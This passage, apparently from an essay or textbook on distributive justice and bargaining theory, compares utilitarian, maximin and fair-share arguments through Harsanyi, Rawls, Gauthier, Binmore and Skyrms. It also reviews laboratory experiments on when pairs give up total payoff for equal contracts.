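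### Rawls and the worst position

The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he denied that they should assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) they follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst possible result is best, and so they judge institutions by how the worst-off person fares. For the three contracts, maximin leads to the same choice as the egalitarian rule, (50,50).

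Maximin is the limiting case of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 10, the gamble between 40 and 120 is worth 43.2, and as the coefficient grows without limit, its value falls towards 40. Harsanyi thought nobody could live by maximin. Someone with a dull job in New York and a wonderful offer in Chicago would have to turn the offer down because the plane might crash, however small the chance. He also thought nobody could avoid using probabilities. If a person chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, her choice shows which result she treats as at least as likely as the other.

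Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answered that maximin as a standard of distribution and as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". He could therefore concede the plane example and keep the standard. But Harsanyi had also attacked the standard directly, with the case of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The drug would restore one to full health and give the other, who is dying of cancer, a few more months. Under maximin, the dying patient gets the drug because that patient is worse off. Rawls replied that he hadn't meant the criterion for small-scale decisions, and Harsanyi pointed out that a health service faces the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients.

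Harsanyi has the stronger argument in this exchange, but his example counts only against giving the worst-off absolute priority. A rule that weighted their gains double or triple could still give the antibiotic to the patient it would cure.

Rawls had a deeper objection, usually known as the separateness of persons. A person may sensibly accept 40 today for the sake of 120 tomorrow, because she will be the one who enjoys it. When the 120 goes to someone else, nothing makes up for her loss. Moehler (2018) reads Rawls's refusal to use equal probabilities as a deliberate moral choice that protects this separateness. If he is right, no result in decision theory can show that the refusal was a mistake.

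Rawls argued partly in Kant's terms that favoring one person because they would benefit more treats the other merely as a means. Harsanyi found this forced, because using someone as a means involves using their body, their abilities or perhaps their property, whereas the patient who goes without the antibiotic has only missed out on something that was never theirs. If missing out did count, (50,50) would also treat the second person as a means, since it deprives them of 70 to spare the first a loss of 10. This is a good reply about medicine in a cupboard, but it is weaker for a bargain, where the second person can't have the 120 without the first person's signature, which is hers to withhold.

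### Fair chances

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued against the premise that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. If (40,120) and (120,40) are equally good, the theory implies that a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either. Yet many people would think the toss is better than handing one person the 120, because it gives both a chance at it.

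The imagined observer has an even chance of 40 or 120 if the pair signs (40,120) and she doesn't know which person she is. She faces the same odds if she knows she is the first person and a coin will decide the contract. Grant, Kajii and colleagues show that requiring her to be indifferent between these two kinds of lottery leads to Harsanyi's utilitarianism, and that it forces her to ignore both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk. The coin matters a great deal to the actual first person, who would otherwise get 40 for certain.

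A utilitarian can still toss the coin, because it breaks a tie without lowering the total. This accommodates Diamond only as long as fairness doesn't reduce the total. If (40,121) becomes available, a utilitarian will choose it for its total of 161, while someone who values fair chances even slightly may still prefer the toss, with a total of 160.

Why is a single toss enough? If a toss was better than simply choosing (120,40), then once the coin lands on (120,40), a second toss seems better than accepting the result, and so on without end. The natural answer is that the loser has already had a fair chance. But then an outcome includes how it came about, and (120,40) after a fair toss is a different outcome from (120,40) by decree. On that description, Diamond's preference is compatible with expected utility theory after all, and a utilitarian can count unfair treatment among the things that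 make a person's life go worse. The drawback is that we can no longer judge the contracts by their numbers alone, because the method of choosing between them affects their value.

### Whether a sum of utilities is a sum of well-being

Amartya Sen, and later Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, or how well people's lives go, whereas the theorem adds up numbers derived from people's preferences among gambles. For each person, these numbers put outcomes in the same order as well-being does, but they may not reflect how much better one outcome is than another.

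Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while a pair with 10 and 0 has the same total well-being but a total utility of only about 3.2. A rule that adds up such utilities is prioritarian, meaning that it favors people who are badly off.

The risk table shows how this affects the choice between the contracts. Suppose the points measure well-being or money, and both people have the same utility function. With a coefficient of 2, the sum of utilities is higher for (40,120), just as each person would take an even chance of 40 or 120 over a sure 50. With a coefficient of 4, the sum is higher for (50,50), just as each would refuse the gamble. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the equal contract can therefore be the better choice even though its total of money is smaller. The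 theorem establishes that we should trade one person's gains against another's exactly as each of them should trade gains against losses in a gamble.

Harsanyi replied that his utilities already measure how much things matter to people. He argued that if a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he does so because he needs a large sum badly and will hardly miss a small one. Sen answered that he could judge levels of welfare by introspection, without looking at anyone's bets.

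Greaves sides with Harsanyi because she thinks "well-being" had no precise scale for him to get wrong. She compares it to asking whether one cube is twice as big as another without saying whether size means side length, face area or volume. If the word is that vague, Harsanyi was free to make it precise by using gambles. Greaves presents this as a question about what a word means, and she may be right. But the answer doesn't change the choice for two people with a contract to sign. They need to know how much less an extra point is worth at 120 than at 40, and they can't learn that from calling the scale "well-being".

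### Roles that never rotate

The self-interested argument fails if the same person gets the 40 every time. After ten meetings she has 400 points instead of the 500 she would have had from equal contracts. Some roles always bring the smaller share. Of the two rival firms, for example, the one with higher costs would always have to close.

But the roles needn't rotate evenly. As the table shows, a person who is neutral towards risk does better under unequal contracts if she gets the 120 more than one time in eight. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the threshold is three times in ten. She can also count her bargains with other people. A woman who always loses when she bargains with her brother may win at work, and may be better off overall if everyone she deals with chooses the largest total. This won't reassure someone whose poverty or illness puts her on the worse side of nearly every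 bargain.

A utilitarian will sometimes take turns without any separate belief in equality. Suppose utility is the logarithm of the points a person has accumulated, so that the coefficient is 1, and the first meeting ended in (40,120). At the second meeting, (120,40) would bring both people to 160 points. The sum of their utilities would then be higher than if they repeated (40,120) and ended up with 80 and 240. But if (120,40) is never available, a utilitarian would choose (40,120) over (50,50) at every meeting, and after ten meetings one person would have 400 points and the other 1,200.

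Both of Harsanyi's theorems still favor (40,120) in that case, provided the coefficient is below about 3.9. They rank the contracts from an impartial point of view, and neither shows that signing is in the first person's interest. If the second person wants her to sign out of self-interest, he has to offer something more, such as the better side of another bargain or, if he can pay her, more than 10 of his 120.

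## The case for fair shares

The person who always gets the 40 can accept everything Harsanyi proved and still ask why she should sign the agreement. Defenders of fair shares start from her question. Some argue that people have reason to keep an agreement only if it rewards their cooperation. Others argue that people have a reason to lie to anyone known to care only about the total, or that equal demands spread through a population because they do well against each other.

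### Agreements people have reason to keep

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* credits Braithwaite as the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) imagined two neighbours who spoil each other's playing: Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter. They are free to play only at the same hour each evening, and an arbitrator has to share out the evenings. Braithwaite gave Matthew 26 evenings in every 43 and Luke 17. Matthew gets more because failing to agree would hurt Luke more. Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke prefers silence.

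In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier looked for a bargain that self-interested people would have reason to keep. His rule, minimax relative concession, has four steps.

1. Establish each party's baseline, which is what that party would have without cooperating.
2. Let each party claim the most it could get without pushing anyone else below their baseline.
3. For each possible agreement, work out what fraction of its claimed gain each party gives up. This is its relative concession.
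4. Choose the agreement whose largest relative concession is smallest.

With the three contracts, each person claims 120. Under (50,50) each gives up 70 of the 120, or 58%. Under (40,120) the first person gives up 80, or 67%, so Gauthier's rule selects (50,50). As Radzvilas (2017) explains, Gauthier measures concessions on a normalized scale of utility gains, which avoids comparing one person's units with another's. For two people, his rule selects the same outcome as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so it too switches to (40,120) once one sibling has moved abroad.

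Gauthier's reason for keeping an agreement after the other side has done its part depends on people being able to tell, at least roughly, who keeps agreements. Koons (1994) calls people who can be judged this way "translucent". If others can usually recognise a cheat, they will leave him out of profitable ventures, so someone with a settled disposition to keep fair agreements can do better than someone who cheats whenever it looks worthwhile.

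This is a good reason to keep agreements that leave you better off, but (40,120) also leaves the first person better off than no agreement. To justify holding out for a fair gain, Gauthier further argues that if she is known to cooperate for any gain, others will offer her as little as they can, so she does better to cooperate only on fair terms. His case for fair shares over merely positive ones therefore depends largely on how other bargainers will behave.

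The economist Ken Binmore arrives at equal gains by a different route. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he treats social life as a game that people play repeatedly, with a vast number of efficient equilibria. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by being the only one to change. He argues that fairness norms evolved as a way of selecting one of these efficient equilibria.

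1. People choose between arrangements by asking what they would accept if they didn't know which role they would occupy.
2. If an outside power could enforce the result, they would choose the largest total, as Harsanyi thought.
3. No such power stands outside a society, so anyone whom the draw has put in the worse role can demand a new one.
4. They will therefore settle on an arrangement that gives neither role a reason to reopen the bargain, which means equal gains.

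The loser of a coin toss between (40,120) and (120,40) has this complaint. But if the two bargainers meet often enough to take turns, each can average 80, which by Binmore's reasoning is better than agreeing to (50,50) every time.

Rawls also asked people to imagine themselves in either role, but Binmore (2007) thinks this device appeals to people because it matches fairness norms they already use, not because they are naturally drawn to Kant's metaphysics. Those norms must include a common unit for comparing gains, which he expects culture to supply. The protection is therefore weaker than it looks, because in Binmore's theory the unit changes over time until the "equal" gains match what Nash's rule would have given the parties. Seabright (2006) adds that people care about others' payoffs, though not always strongly, and that the theory would be more useful if it allowed for this.

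### Profitable lies

Suppose an arbitrator who wants the largest total asks Luke and Matthew what two plans are worth to them. If they alternate evenings, each gains 50. If Matthew has most of the evenings, Luke gains 40 and Matthew 55. With honest answers the totals are 100 and 95, so the arbitrator has them alternate. But if Matthew says the second plan is worth 120 to him, its reported total rises to 160 and the arbitrator adopts it. Matthew gains 5, Luke loses 10, and the true total falls by 5. Luke's natural defence is to exaggerate too, and then the arbitrator is adding up exaggerated figures from both of them.

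An arbitrator who maximizes the smaller gain can ignore this boast, because Luke's 40 remains the smaller number however large a gain Matthew claims. But Matthew can also lie by understating his gain from alternating. If he says that alternating is worth only 30 to him, the smaller gain is 30 under alternation and 40 under his plan, so he gets his plan. Understating a gain is the more familiar trick. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, mentions the buyer who would pay a high price but pretends to be uninterested.

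Nash's rule rewards people who seem willing to take risks, so they lie about that instead. In a case Gómez works through, which has the same structure as the fuel example, the more cautious party gets a third of the goods by telling the truth and half by claiming to be neutral towards risk. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, reports the general result, due to Kannai and to Crawford and Varian. Under Nash's rule, whatever the other party does, each does best to declare the least cautious utility function that fits its preferences. If they are dividing a single good, these lies produce an equal split.

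This result assumes that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. Under that assumption, two liars would reach an equal division that neither had asked for, which would be a surprising argument for fair shares. When Gómez removes the restriction, the cautious party can end up with anything from a quarter to a half, and whoever commits to a lie first has the advantage.

Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that, under a few further assumptions, liars can exploit any rule that always selects efficient agreements. *Lying in negotiations* suggests that the only rules immune to lying are variants of a random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person picks the outcome. This works well with the three contracts, where the dictator takes 120 and leaves 40, so each person can expect 80. It works badly with the fuel, because the dictator takes all of it. A can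 then expect a utility of 30 and B 60, whereas Nash's rule would have given them 40 and 69.3.

Splitting the evenings, the litres or the pounds equally avoids the problem, because anyone can count them and nobody has to report a feeling. The strategic argument is therefore a strong reason to divide something visible equally, but not to equalise utility. The drawback of equal amounts is that a person who badly needs the fuel gets no more than one who hardly wants it.

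Some procedures push self-interested people towards equal gains. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) describes one that Bossert and Tan devised in 1995. Two parties state their demands. If the demands are incompatible, they try again, but the procedure restricts whoever demanded the larger gain. In the only equilibrium, both aim for the egalitarian agreement. Somebody still has to determine who demanded more, which is easy when the gains are money but hard when they are enjoyment.

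### How equal demands spread

The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked why an equal split seems so obvious in the first place. His model, in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), uses a game in which two players each demand part of a cake without consulting the other. If the demands add up to more than the whole cake, both get nothing. Some players always demand a third, some a half and some two thirds. In each round they meet at random, and players who get more cake leave more offspring with the same habit. (The offspring can equally be people who copy a successful habit.)

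Write *m* for the proportion of modest players, who demand a third, and *g* for the proportion of greedy ones, who demand two thirds. The average payoffs are

$$\text{modest: } \tfrac13, \qquad \text{half: } \tfrac12(1-g), \qquad \text{greedy: } \tfrac23 m.$$

If everyone demands half, a greedy newcomer gets nothing and a modest one gets a third, so neither can spread. But a population split evenly between modest and greedy players is also stable. Both kinds average a third, while a lone player who demands half averages only a quarter, because half of the people she meets are greedy. On average a third of the cake is wasted, so this population is bad for the total as well as for fairness.

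More starting mixes lead to equal demands than to the trap, but a substantial number lead to the trap. Skyrms then supposed that players meet their own kind somewhat more often than they would by chance. If *p* is the proportion of a type, its members meet each other with probability *p* + *e*(1 − *p*). When *e* is 0.2, the trap practically disappears. Greedy players now waste more of their meetings on each other, so without fair players, they would settle at 37.5% of the population instead of half. A rare player who demands half would then average 0.35, more than the third that the others average, so fair players would spread.

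D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, doubt that meetings would work this way. People who demand half have a reason to seek each other out, but modest players get their third from anyone, and greedy players do best to avoid each other. D'Arms and colleagues built a simulation with a finite population and first reproduced Skyrms's results. When only the players who demanded half sought each other out, the trap returned. When greedy players could also avoid each other, with the same limited success, the range of starting mixes that led to the trap grew by about 67%. Lowering both types' payoffs to reflect the effort of being choosy enlarged it by roughly another 13%.

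They concede that children who learn from their parents and neighbours may well meet others with the same habits. Alexander explored that possibility in a reply, using a model in which players have fixed neighbours, so similar players tend to meet without anyone choosing partners. The dispute is then about how people come to meet, which probably differs between a village and a market.

Peyton Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) models bargaining between two groups, such as landlords and tenants. A member of one group meets a member of the other, and each states a demand. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) describes these bargainers as playing whatever would have worked best against recent play, without thinking further ahead. Each bargainer knows only a sample of past demands, and occasionally someone makes a mistake. If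 mistakes are rare enough, one division prevails nearly all the time in the long run. When both groups draw on equally large samples, that division is the one Nash's rule selects.

In the fuel example, suppose the custom is an equal split, and a few members of one group mistakenly demand one percentage point more. Someone in A's position should give way once more than 2% of the demands she remembers are of this sort, because she risks getting nothing if she holds out for half. Someone in B's position should give way at just over 1%, because the last point of fuel adds less to B's utility. Fewer mistakes are therefore needed to make B's side yield, and the custom drifts in A's favor. The drift stops when A has two thirds, because each side then gives way at about 1.5%.

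So Young's model doesn't generally select equal shares, but it does if people sometimes bargain as landlords and sometimes as tenants, since neither role can then belong to a more cautious group. The division also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. In *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017), people make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it, and customs still settle on Nash's division. If people also depart from custom only in their own favor, customs settle on a different division.

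These models help explain why an equal split seems obvious to people who often trade places, but they do much less to justify it. The same kind of process can sustain a society in which half the people habitually take two thirds, and nobody would call that fair just because it is stable.

### What should be equal

Suppose two partners earn £100 from a job. The first worked 30 hours and the second 10, and both would have paid £1 an hour to avoid the work. An "equal" split could mean at least three things.

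| What the partners equalize | First partner's pay | Second partner's pay | First's gain after effort | Second's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £50 | £50 | £20 | £40 |
| Gain after effort | £60 | £40 | £30 | £30 |
| Pay per hour | £75 | £25 | £45 | £15 |

If the partners bargain before starting, no agreement means no work, and equal gains give the first partner £60. If they bargain afterwards, she has already spent her effort and can't get it back by refusing. Both now gain only what they are paid, so equal gains mean £50 each. If her share of the work had cost her £60, she would have foreseen a loss of £10 and never begun.

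Custom doesn't necessarily solve this. In the model in *Evolution, Investment, and Bargaining* (2023), a party's share of the joint proceeds shrinks as its own investment becomes more costly, so the people who sacrifice most to create the gain also receive a smaller share of it. In *Egalitarianism. An evolutionary perspective*, Bagnoli and Negroni (2013) find that norms about how much to invest and how to divide the proceeds have to develop together.

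Equal sacrifice, which Gauthier's relative concessions resemble, doesn't reward hours in themselves. Both partners can claim a gain of up to £60, the whole £100 minus £40 of effort, so equal concessions again give them a gain of £30 each. Defenders can say that this repays the first partner's extra effort in full and shares only what is left. Someone who thinks the longer worker created most of the £100 will still prefer a split of £75 and £25. Appealing to equality can't settle the disagreement, because both sides treat the partners equally in some respect.

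### Where the gains begin

Dividing the gains equally preserves whatever inequality existed beforehand. If a landowner has £40 to fall back on and a labourer has nothing, and together they can produce £100, equal gains leave the owner with £70 and the labourer with £30. That may be acceptable if the owner saved the £40, but if the owner's grandfather stole it from the labourer's, the rule preserves the full £40 advantage that came from the theft.

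The same worry applies on a smaller scale to Braithwaite's neighbours. Matthew gets nine more evenings than Luke because he can stand the noise, which hardly seems to make him deserve them. Rawls objected that giving people shares according to their power to threaten isn't a conception of justice at all.

Gauthier replies by correcting the baseline. As Koons explains, Gauthier measures gains from a state of nature without coercion, so a party can't count the profits of force as part of its starting position. If the landowner's £40 is stolen, he should start from zero and the split should be £50 each. A self-interested landowner who still has the £40 needs a reason to agree to this. Gauthier answers that his victims would otherwise have little reason to honor the bargain once the coercion stopped. He imagines slaves who promise to keep serving their masters if their chains are removed, but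 stop serving once the chains are gone.

That is persuasive about chains but less so about an old theft, since the labourer may have no better offer and no way to enforce her claim. Binmore instead starts from a society's present arrangements, because reform has to begin from where people are. His version is easier to put into practice and gives the labourer less. Neither theory offers much to someone who can't contribute to joint production. Hardin's *Bargaining for Justice* (published online in 2009) makes a related criticism, calling Gauthier's theory of distributive justice partial because it covers only the gains from cooperation and not what people would have had anyway.

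### A loss of 1 and a gain of 950

Suppose two people must choose between (50,50) and (49,1000), and both get nothing if they disagree. The egalitarian rule selects (50,50) because the worse-off person gets 50 rather than 49. One person avoids a loss of 1, while the other misses a gain of 950. This objection from waste is the hardest one for a defender of equal gains to answer.

Gauthier's rule avoids it here. The first person can claim 50 and the second 1,000, so (49,1000) requires a 2% concession from the first, while (50,50) requires a 95% concession from the second. If (1000,49) is also available, both can claim 1,000, and the rule selects (50,50) because its largest concession is 95%, against 95.1% for either unequal contract. But tossing a coin or taking turns between the two unequal contracts would give each person an average of 524.5, and the rule would select either method over the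 equal contract.

The defender's best reply is that refusing may be a way of asking for a share. If the second person can give her even 2 of his 1,000, both do better than under (50,50). If he won't, he is being as stubborn as she is and is equally to blame for the lost 950. The reply is convincing whenever he has something divisible to offer, but it fails for a house or an operation that only one person can use.

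A different reply is that the payoffs don't reflect everything she stands to lose. With 1,000, the second person might buy the land around her, or outbid her the next time they want the same thing, so her 49 would soon be worth less than it appears. Or the payoffs might be doses of a drug, and she might need all 50 to survive. In both cases, refusing is sensible because her true loss is much larger than 1.

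If the numbers already include everything that matters, it is very hard to defend (50,50) as better than (49,1000). A rule that gave her gains ten or even a hundred times the weight of his would still favor (49,1000), and so would almost anyone who had an even chance of being either person. Someone who preferred a sure 50 to that gamble would need a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 35, whereas about 4 was enough to prefer a sure 50 to an even chance of 40 or 120.

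A defender can abandon (50,50) in this case without abandoning fair shares in general, because the case for equality is weakest when a very small sacrifice brings a very large gain. The remaining argument is for refusing as a policy. If everyone knows that a bargainer will give up 1 whenever someone else claims to gain 950, many people will make that claim. Refusing may then save her more over many bargains than is lost in this one, provided that the people she deals with later hear about it and the gain of 950 was in doubt to begin with.

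## What people agree on when equality costs money

A person can accept any of these arguments and still behave differently when her own money is at stake. To find out what people do, Galeotti and colleagues kept the two unequal contracts at (40,120) and (120,40) and lowered the equal contract from (80,80) to (30,30) in steps of 10. Each participant played 22 rounds, and a computer picked three of them for payment. The table gives the percentage of pairs that reached each result and the average total per pair, counting a failure to agree as zero.

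| Equal contract | Signed it | Signed an unequal contract | No agreement | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80,80) | 94.6% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 157 |
| (70,70) | 83.0% | 17.0% | 0% | 143 |
| (60,60) | 78.6% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 114 |
| (50,50) | 46.4% | 42.9% | 10.7% | 115 |
| (40,40) | 3.6% | 85.5% | 10.9% | 140 |
| (30,30) | 7.1% | 80.4% | 12.5% | 133 |

At (80,80) the equal contract also has the largest total, so the pair loses nothing by signing it. At (60,60) the pair gives up 40 points by signing it, but more than three quarters of the pairs still did. The share fell to 46% at (50,50) and almost to zero at (40,40), where switching to an unequal contract no longer leaves either person with fewer points.

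The percentages at 70, 60 and 50 fell from 83 to 46, so many participants must have weighed what equality cost. The percentages would have been about the same if some participants had always signed an efficient equal contract and the rest had always gone for the largest total.

Pairs could also earn more when the equal contract was worse. They averaged 114 points when it paid 60 each and 140 when it paid 40 each, because the lower payoff led them to choose the unequal contracts. Someone who cared only about the total would therefore have a reason to leave out a tolerable equal contract. But more negotiations failed as the equal contract got worse, often because both people held out for the 120.

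### A bigger prize for one person

Galeotti and colleagues also held the equal contract at (50,50) and raised the larger payoff in the unequal contracts from 70 to 120 and then to 240. They ran each menu in two versions, one with both unequal contracts and one with only the contract that favors the second person.

| Larger payoff | Points gained per point lost | Signed (50,50), two unequal contracts | Signed (50,50), one unequal contract | No agreement, two unequal contracts | No agreement, one unequal contract |
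|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 | 71.4% | 60.7% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 120 | 7 | 46.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| 240 | 19 | 36.4% | 30.4% | 12.7% | 8.9% |

More people signed the unequal contracts as they became more unequal, presumably because they also offered a larger total and a bigger prize. Most of the change came between 70 and 120. When there were two unequal contracts, equal agreements fell further at 240, but the drop was small enough to be chance.

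When the only alternative to (50,50) was (40,240), 30% of pairs still signed the equal contract and 9% signed nothing. The person on the worse side could have given up 50p to get a stranger another £9.50. This is a milder, real-money version of the choice between (50,50) and (49,1000).

They may not have cared about equality, though. Someone who wants only money for herself prefers £2.50 to £2, and she may have held out longer than her partner. In a pair that signed (40,240), one person may have wanted £12 and the other may have been afraid of leaving with nothing.

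Menus are more revealing when neither person would earn more from the equal contract. When pairs chose between (40,40) and (40,120), 93% signed the unequal contract, although the first person gained nothing and let a stranger have an extra £4. When they chose between (50,50) and (60,240), 55 of 56 pairs signed the unequal contract and the other pair failed to agree. In both cases, people who hated being behind could have held out for equality, but hardly anyone did.

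Pairs had more trouble when (240,60) was added to the second of these menus. 14% left with nothing and 9% signed (50,50), although either unequal contract would have given each person at least 60. Participants seem to have minded inequality much less than losing the contest over who would benefit from it.

### The pull of the middle

Pairs signed the equal contract 40% of the time when the menu had two unequal contracts, and 35% of the time when it had one. This violates Nash's independence axiom, under which removing an option that nobody chose should not make the chosen one less popular. Galeotti and colleagues call this a compromise effect, because (50,50) is a compromise between the two people's preferred contracts when (120,40) is on the menu, but is the first person's favorite when (120,40) is removed.

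The effect is fairly small. It appears in eight of the eleven pairs of menus and reverses in the other three, and the overall difference is only just statistically significant. Negotiations also failed more often with two unequal contracts. Among pairs of bargainers who signed a contract, the gap is slightly wider, at 43% against 36%.

An earlier test found no such effect. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an experiment in which Nydegger and Owen asked ten pairs of students to divide a dollar, and another ten pairs to do the same with one person in each pair limited to 60 cents. All twenty pairs split the dollar equally. But an equal split didn't reduce the total, so the students had little reason to choose anything else, with or without the cap.

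### Rock-paper-scissors

The instructions did not include a coin toss, so some participants chose between contracts by playing rock-paper-scissors. The two people would agree in the chat to type "rock", "paper" or "scissors" when the clock reached, say, 90 seconds, and then both click on the contract that the winner preferred. They did this in 25% of the rounds with two unequal contracts, which produced almost half of the unequal agreements in those rounds. In another 14% of those agreements, one person had opened by offering the other the larger share.

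The loser nearly always signed. On the menu with (50,50), a loser could gain 10 points, worth 50p, by holding out for the equal contract. Only three of the 22 rounds counted, so breaking the promise was worth about 7p on average. This is good evidence that people keep such promises when doing so costs them very little, but it is little evidence of how siblings who have just lost a house would behave.

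Participants used chance to share an advantage fairly, not to settle disagreements in general. When the menu had only one unequal contract, they played rock-paper-scissors in 2% of rounds. On the menu of (60,60) and (40,120), one person proposed the equal contract and the other the unequal one in 30% of conversations, but no pair played the game. An even toss between those contracts would have given the first person an average of 50 and the second 90, so the first had no reason to agree to it.

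Some bargainers also made the utilitarian argument in their chats. When the choice was between (50,50) and (40,120), bargainers mentioned costs and benefits in 39% of the conversations, with remarks like "I gain more than you lose". In 24%, they referred to other rounds, for example to past bad luck, general rules or karma. A person who expects to be on the better side in a later round has a selfish reason to accept 40 now.

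Galeotti and colleagues reply that if people had coordinated on a rule for all 22 rounds, they would have signed equal contracts at about the same rate on every menu. This rules out a rule like "always choose the largest total", but not a looser understanding that people should give way when the other person has much more to gain. Self-interested people, too, might want others to follow such an understanding.

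### Tickets, chips and dollars

In 1975, Nydegger and Owen had already seen people give up money for equality. They gave ten pairs 60 poker chips to divide, each worth one cent to one person and two cents to the other. Every pair gave 40 chips to the person who got one cent per chip and 20 to the other, so that each received 40 cents. Splitting the chips equally would have earned each pair 90 cents in total instead of 80.

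Money is an awkward measure for testing bargaining theories because an experimenter doesn't know how much another dollar matters to each participant. Roth and Malouf avoided this problem in a 1979 experiment by having pairs divide 100 lottery tickets. A player with 40 tickets had a 40% chance of winning her own prize and otherwise got nothing. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, 40 tickets are worth 0.4 to her, whatever her attitude to risk. Both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore predict a 50–50 division of the tickets, however unequal the prizes are.

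In one version the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Participants who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally. Those who knew both prizes gave about 67 tickets, on average, to the person with the small prize. Equal expected winnings would have required 75. If each pair used all its tickets, the move from 50 to 67 lowered the expected total from $2.50 to about $2.07, so knowing both prizes made people give up part of the total for a more equal result. (There were only 11 such pairs, and they varied a good deal.)

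*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a follow-up in which Roth and two colleagues stated the prizes in chips and told each participant how many chips the other could win, but not how many dollars the chips were worth. One person often stood to win far more chips, yet the pairs again divided the tickets about equally. Evidently a gap in dollars gave people a reason to depart from equal tickets that a gap in chips did not.

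The argument for equal winnings appealed mostly to the person it helped. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) used prizes of $20 and $5 and varied who knew both. The results depended mostly on whether the person with the $5 prize knew. If people with the $20 prize had cared strongly about equal winnings, they should have offered extra tickets even when they alone knew about the gap. According to Stanford University's lecture set *Nash Bargaining*, when participants weren't sure what the other person knew, 8% of pairs failed to agree if neither knew both prizes, and 33% failed if only the person with the $5 prize did. In the latter case, the person with the $5 prize could see a good argument for more tickets, but the other person had no independent way to check it.

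Roth and Schoumaker then tried to give bargainers different expectations of what the other side would accept. One player in each pair could win $40 and the other $10. Participants first spent 15 rounds bargaining with a computer program that they took for a person. Some programs steered them towards 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player, which gives both an expected $8, and others steered them towards 50 each. The participants then bargained with each other and could see how their partners had behaved in recent rounds. Those who had come to expect different divisions got different payoffs, so 15 rounds of experience were enough to produce differences that an observer might otherwise have put down to temperament.

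Only three earlier studies had varied the conflict between equality and the total, by Galeotti and colleagues' count, and each had a limitation.

- Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) raised the large prize and lowered the small one, which made equal winnings less popular. But the change made equality pay less at the same time as it made inequality pay more, so either could have been the cause.
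- Herreiner and Puppe (2010) gave pairs ten minutes to divide four indivisible objects. They proposed that people look for the most equal division and accept it if it is Pareto efficient. Their equal divisions came very close to the largest total, however, and when equality cost 60 points out of 160, fewer than half of Galeotti and colleagues' pairs behaved this way.
- Isoni and colleagues (2014) had people claim valuable objects on a "bargaining table". The equal division either had the largest total or was inefficient, with nothing in between.

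### Two ways to care about someone else's money

Economists have two common formulas for people who care about more than their own payoff. Fehr and Schmidt's (1999) describes someone who dislikes inequality. If *x*ᵢ is a person's own payoff and *x*ⱼ the other person's, then

$$u_i=x_i-\alpha_i\max(x_j-x_i,0)-\beta_i\max(x_i-x_j,0).$$

The parameter α measures how much a bargainer minds having less than the other person, and β how much she minds having more. Galeotti and colleagues assume that β is less than 1 and no larger than α, so nobody minds being ahead more than being behind.

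Charness and Rabin's (2002) formula describes social-welfare preferences, under which she values the other person's payoff as well as her own:

$$u_i=\begin{cases}(1-\sigma_i)x_i+\sigma_i x_j & \text{if } x_i\le x_j\\(1-\rho_i)x_i+\rho_i x_j & \text{if } x_i>x_j.\end{cases}$$

Here σ is the weight she gives the other person when she is behind, and ρ is the weight when she is ahead. The weight σ is below one half and no larger than ρ, so she may be more generous when she is ahead. If all these parameters are zero, both formulas describe a selfish person.

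For the person who would get the 40, the other person's larger payoff lowers the value of the unequal contract under Fehr and Schmidt's formula and raises it under Charness and Rabin's. Under the first, (40,120) is worth 40 − 80α, which is always less than the 50 she gets from the equal contract. Under the second, it is worth 40 + 80σ, which is more than 50 when σ is above one eighth. That threshold falls to one twentieth if the 120 becomes 240, and rises to one third if it becomes 70. A population with a range of values for σ would therefore give up the equal contract gradually as the other person's gain grows, much as the pairs did.

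Acceptance also puts an upper limit on α. Sixty-one percent of pairs signed (40,240) when the alternative was (50,50), though the person getting 40 could have refused and left both with nothing. Since (40,240) is worth 40 − 200α to her, she prefers it to nothing only if α is below 0.2.

### Guessing the mix of people

Galeotti and colleagues asked what mixture of selfish, inequality-averse and social-welfare types would produce their results. The answer depends on how pairs settle their differences.

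Suppose that pairs follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Selfish and inequality-averse people would then sign the equal contract whenever it is efficient and the menu has two unequal contracts. An unequal agreement requires at least one person with social-welfare preferences. On the menu with 240, about half of the pairs signed an unequal contract. If *q* is the proportion of people with social-welfare preferences and pairs form at random, then

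$$1-(1-q)^2=0.5,$$

so *q* is about 29%. This is a lower bound, because some people who signed the equal contract may have had such preferences too.

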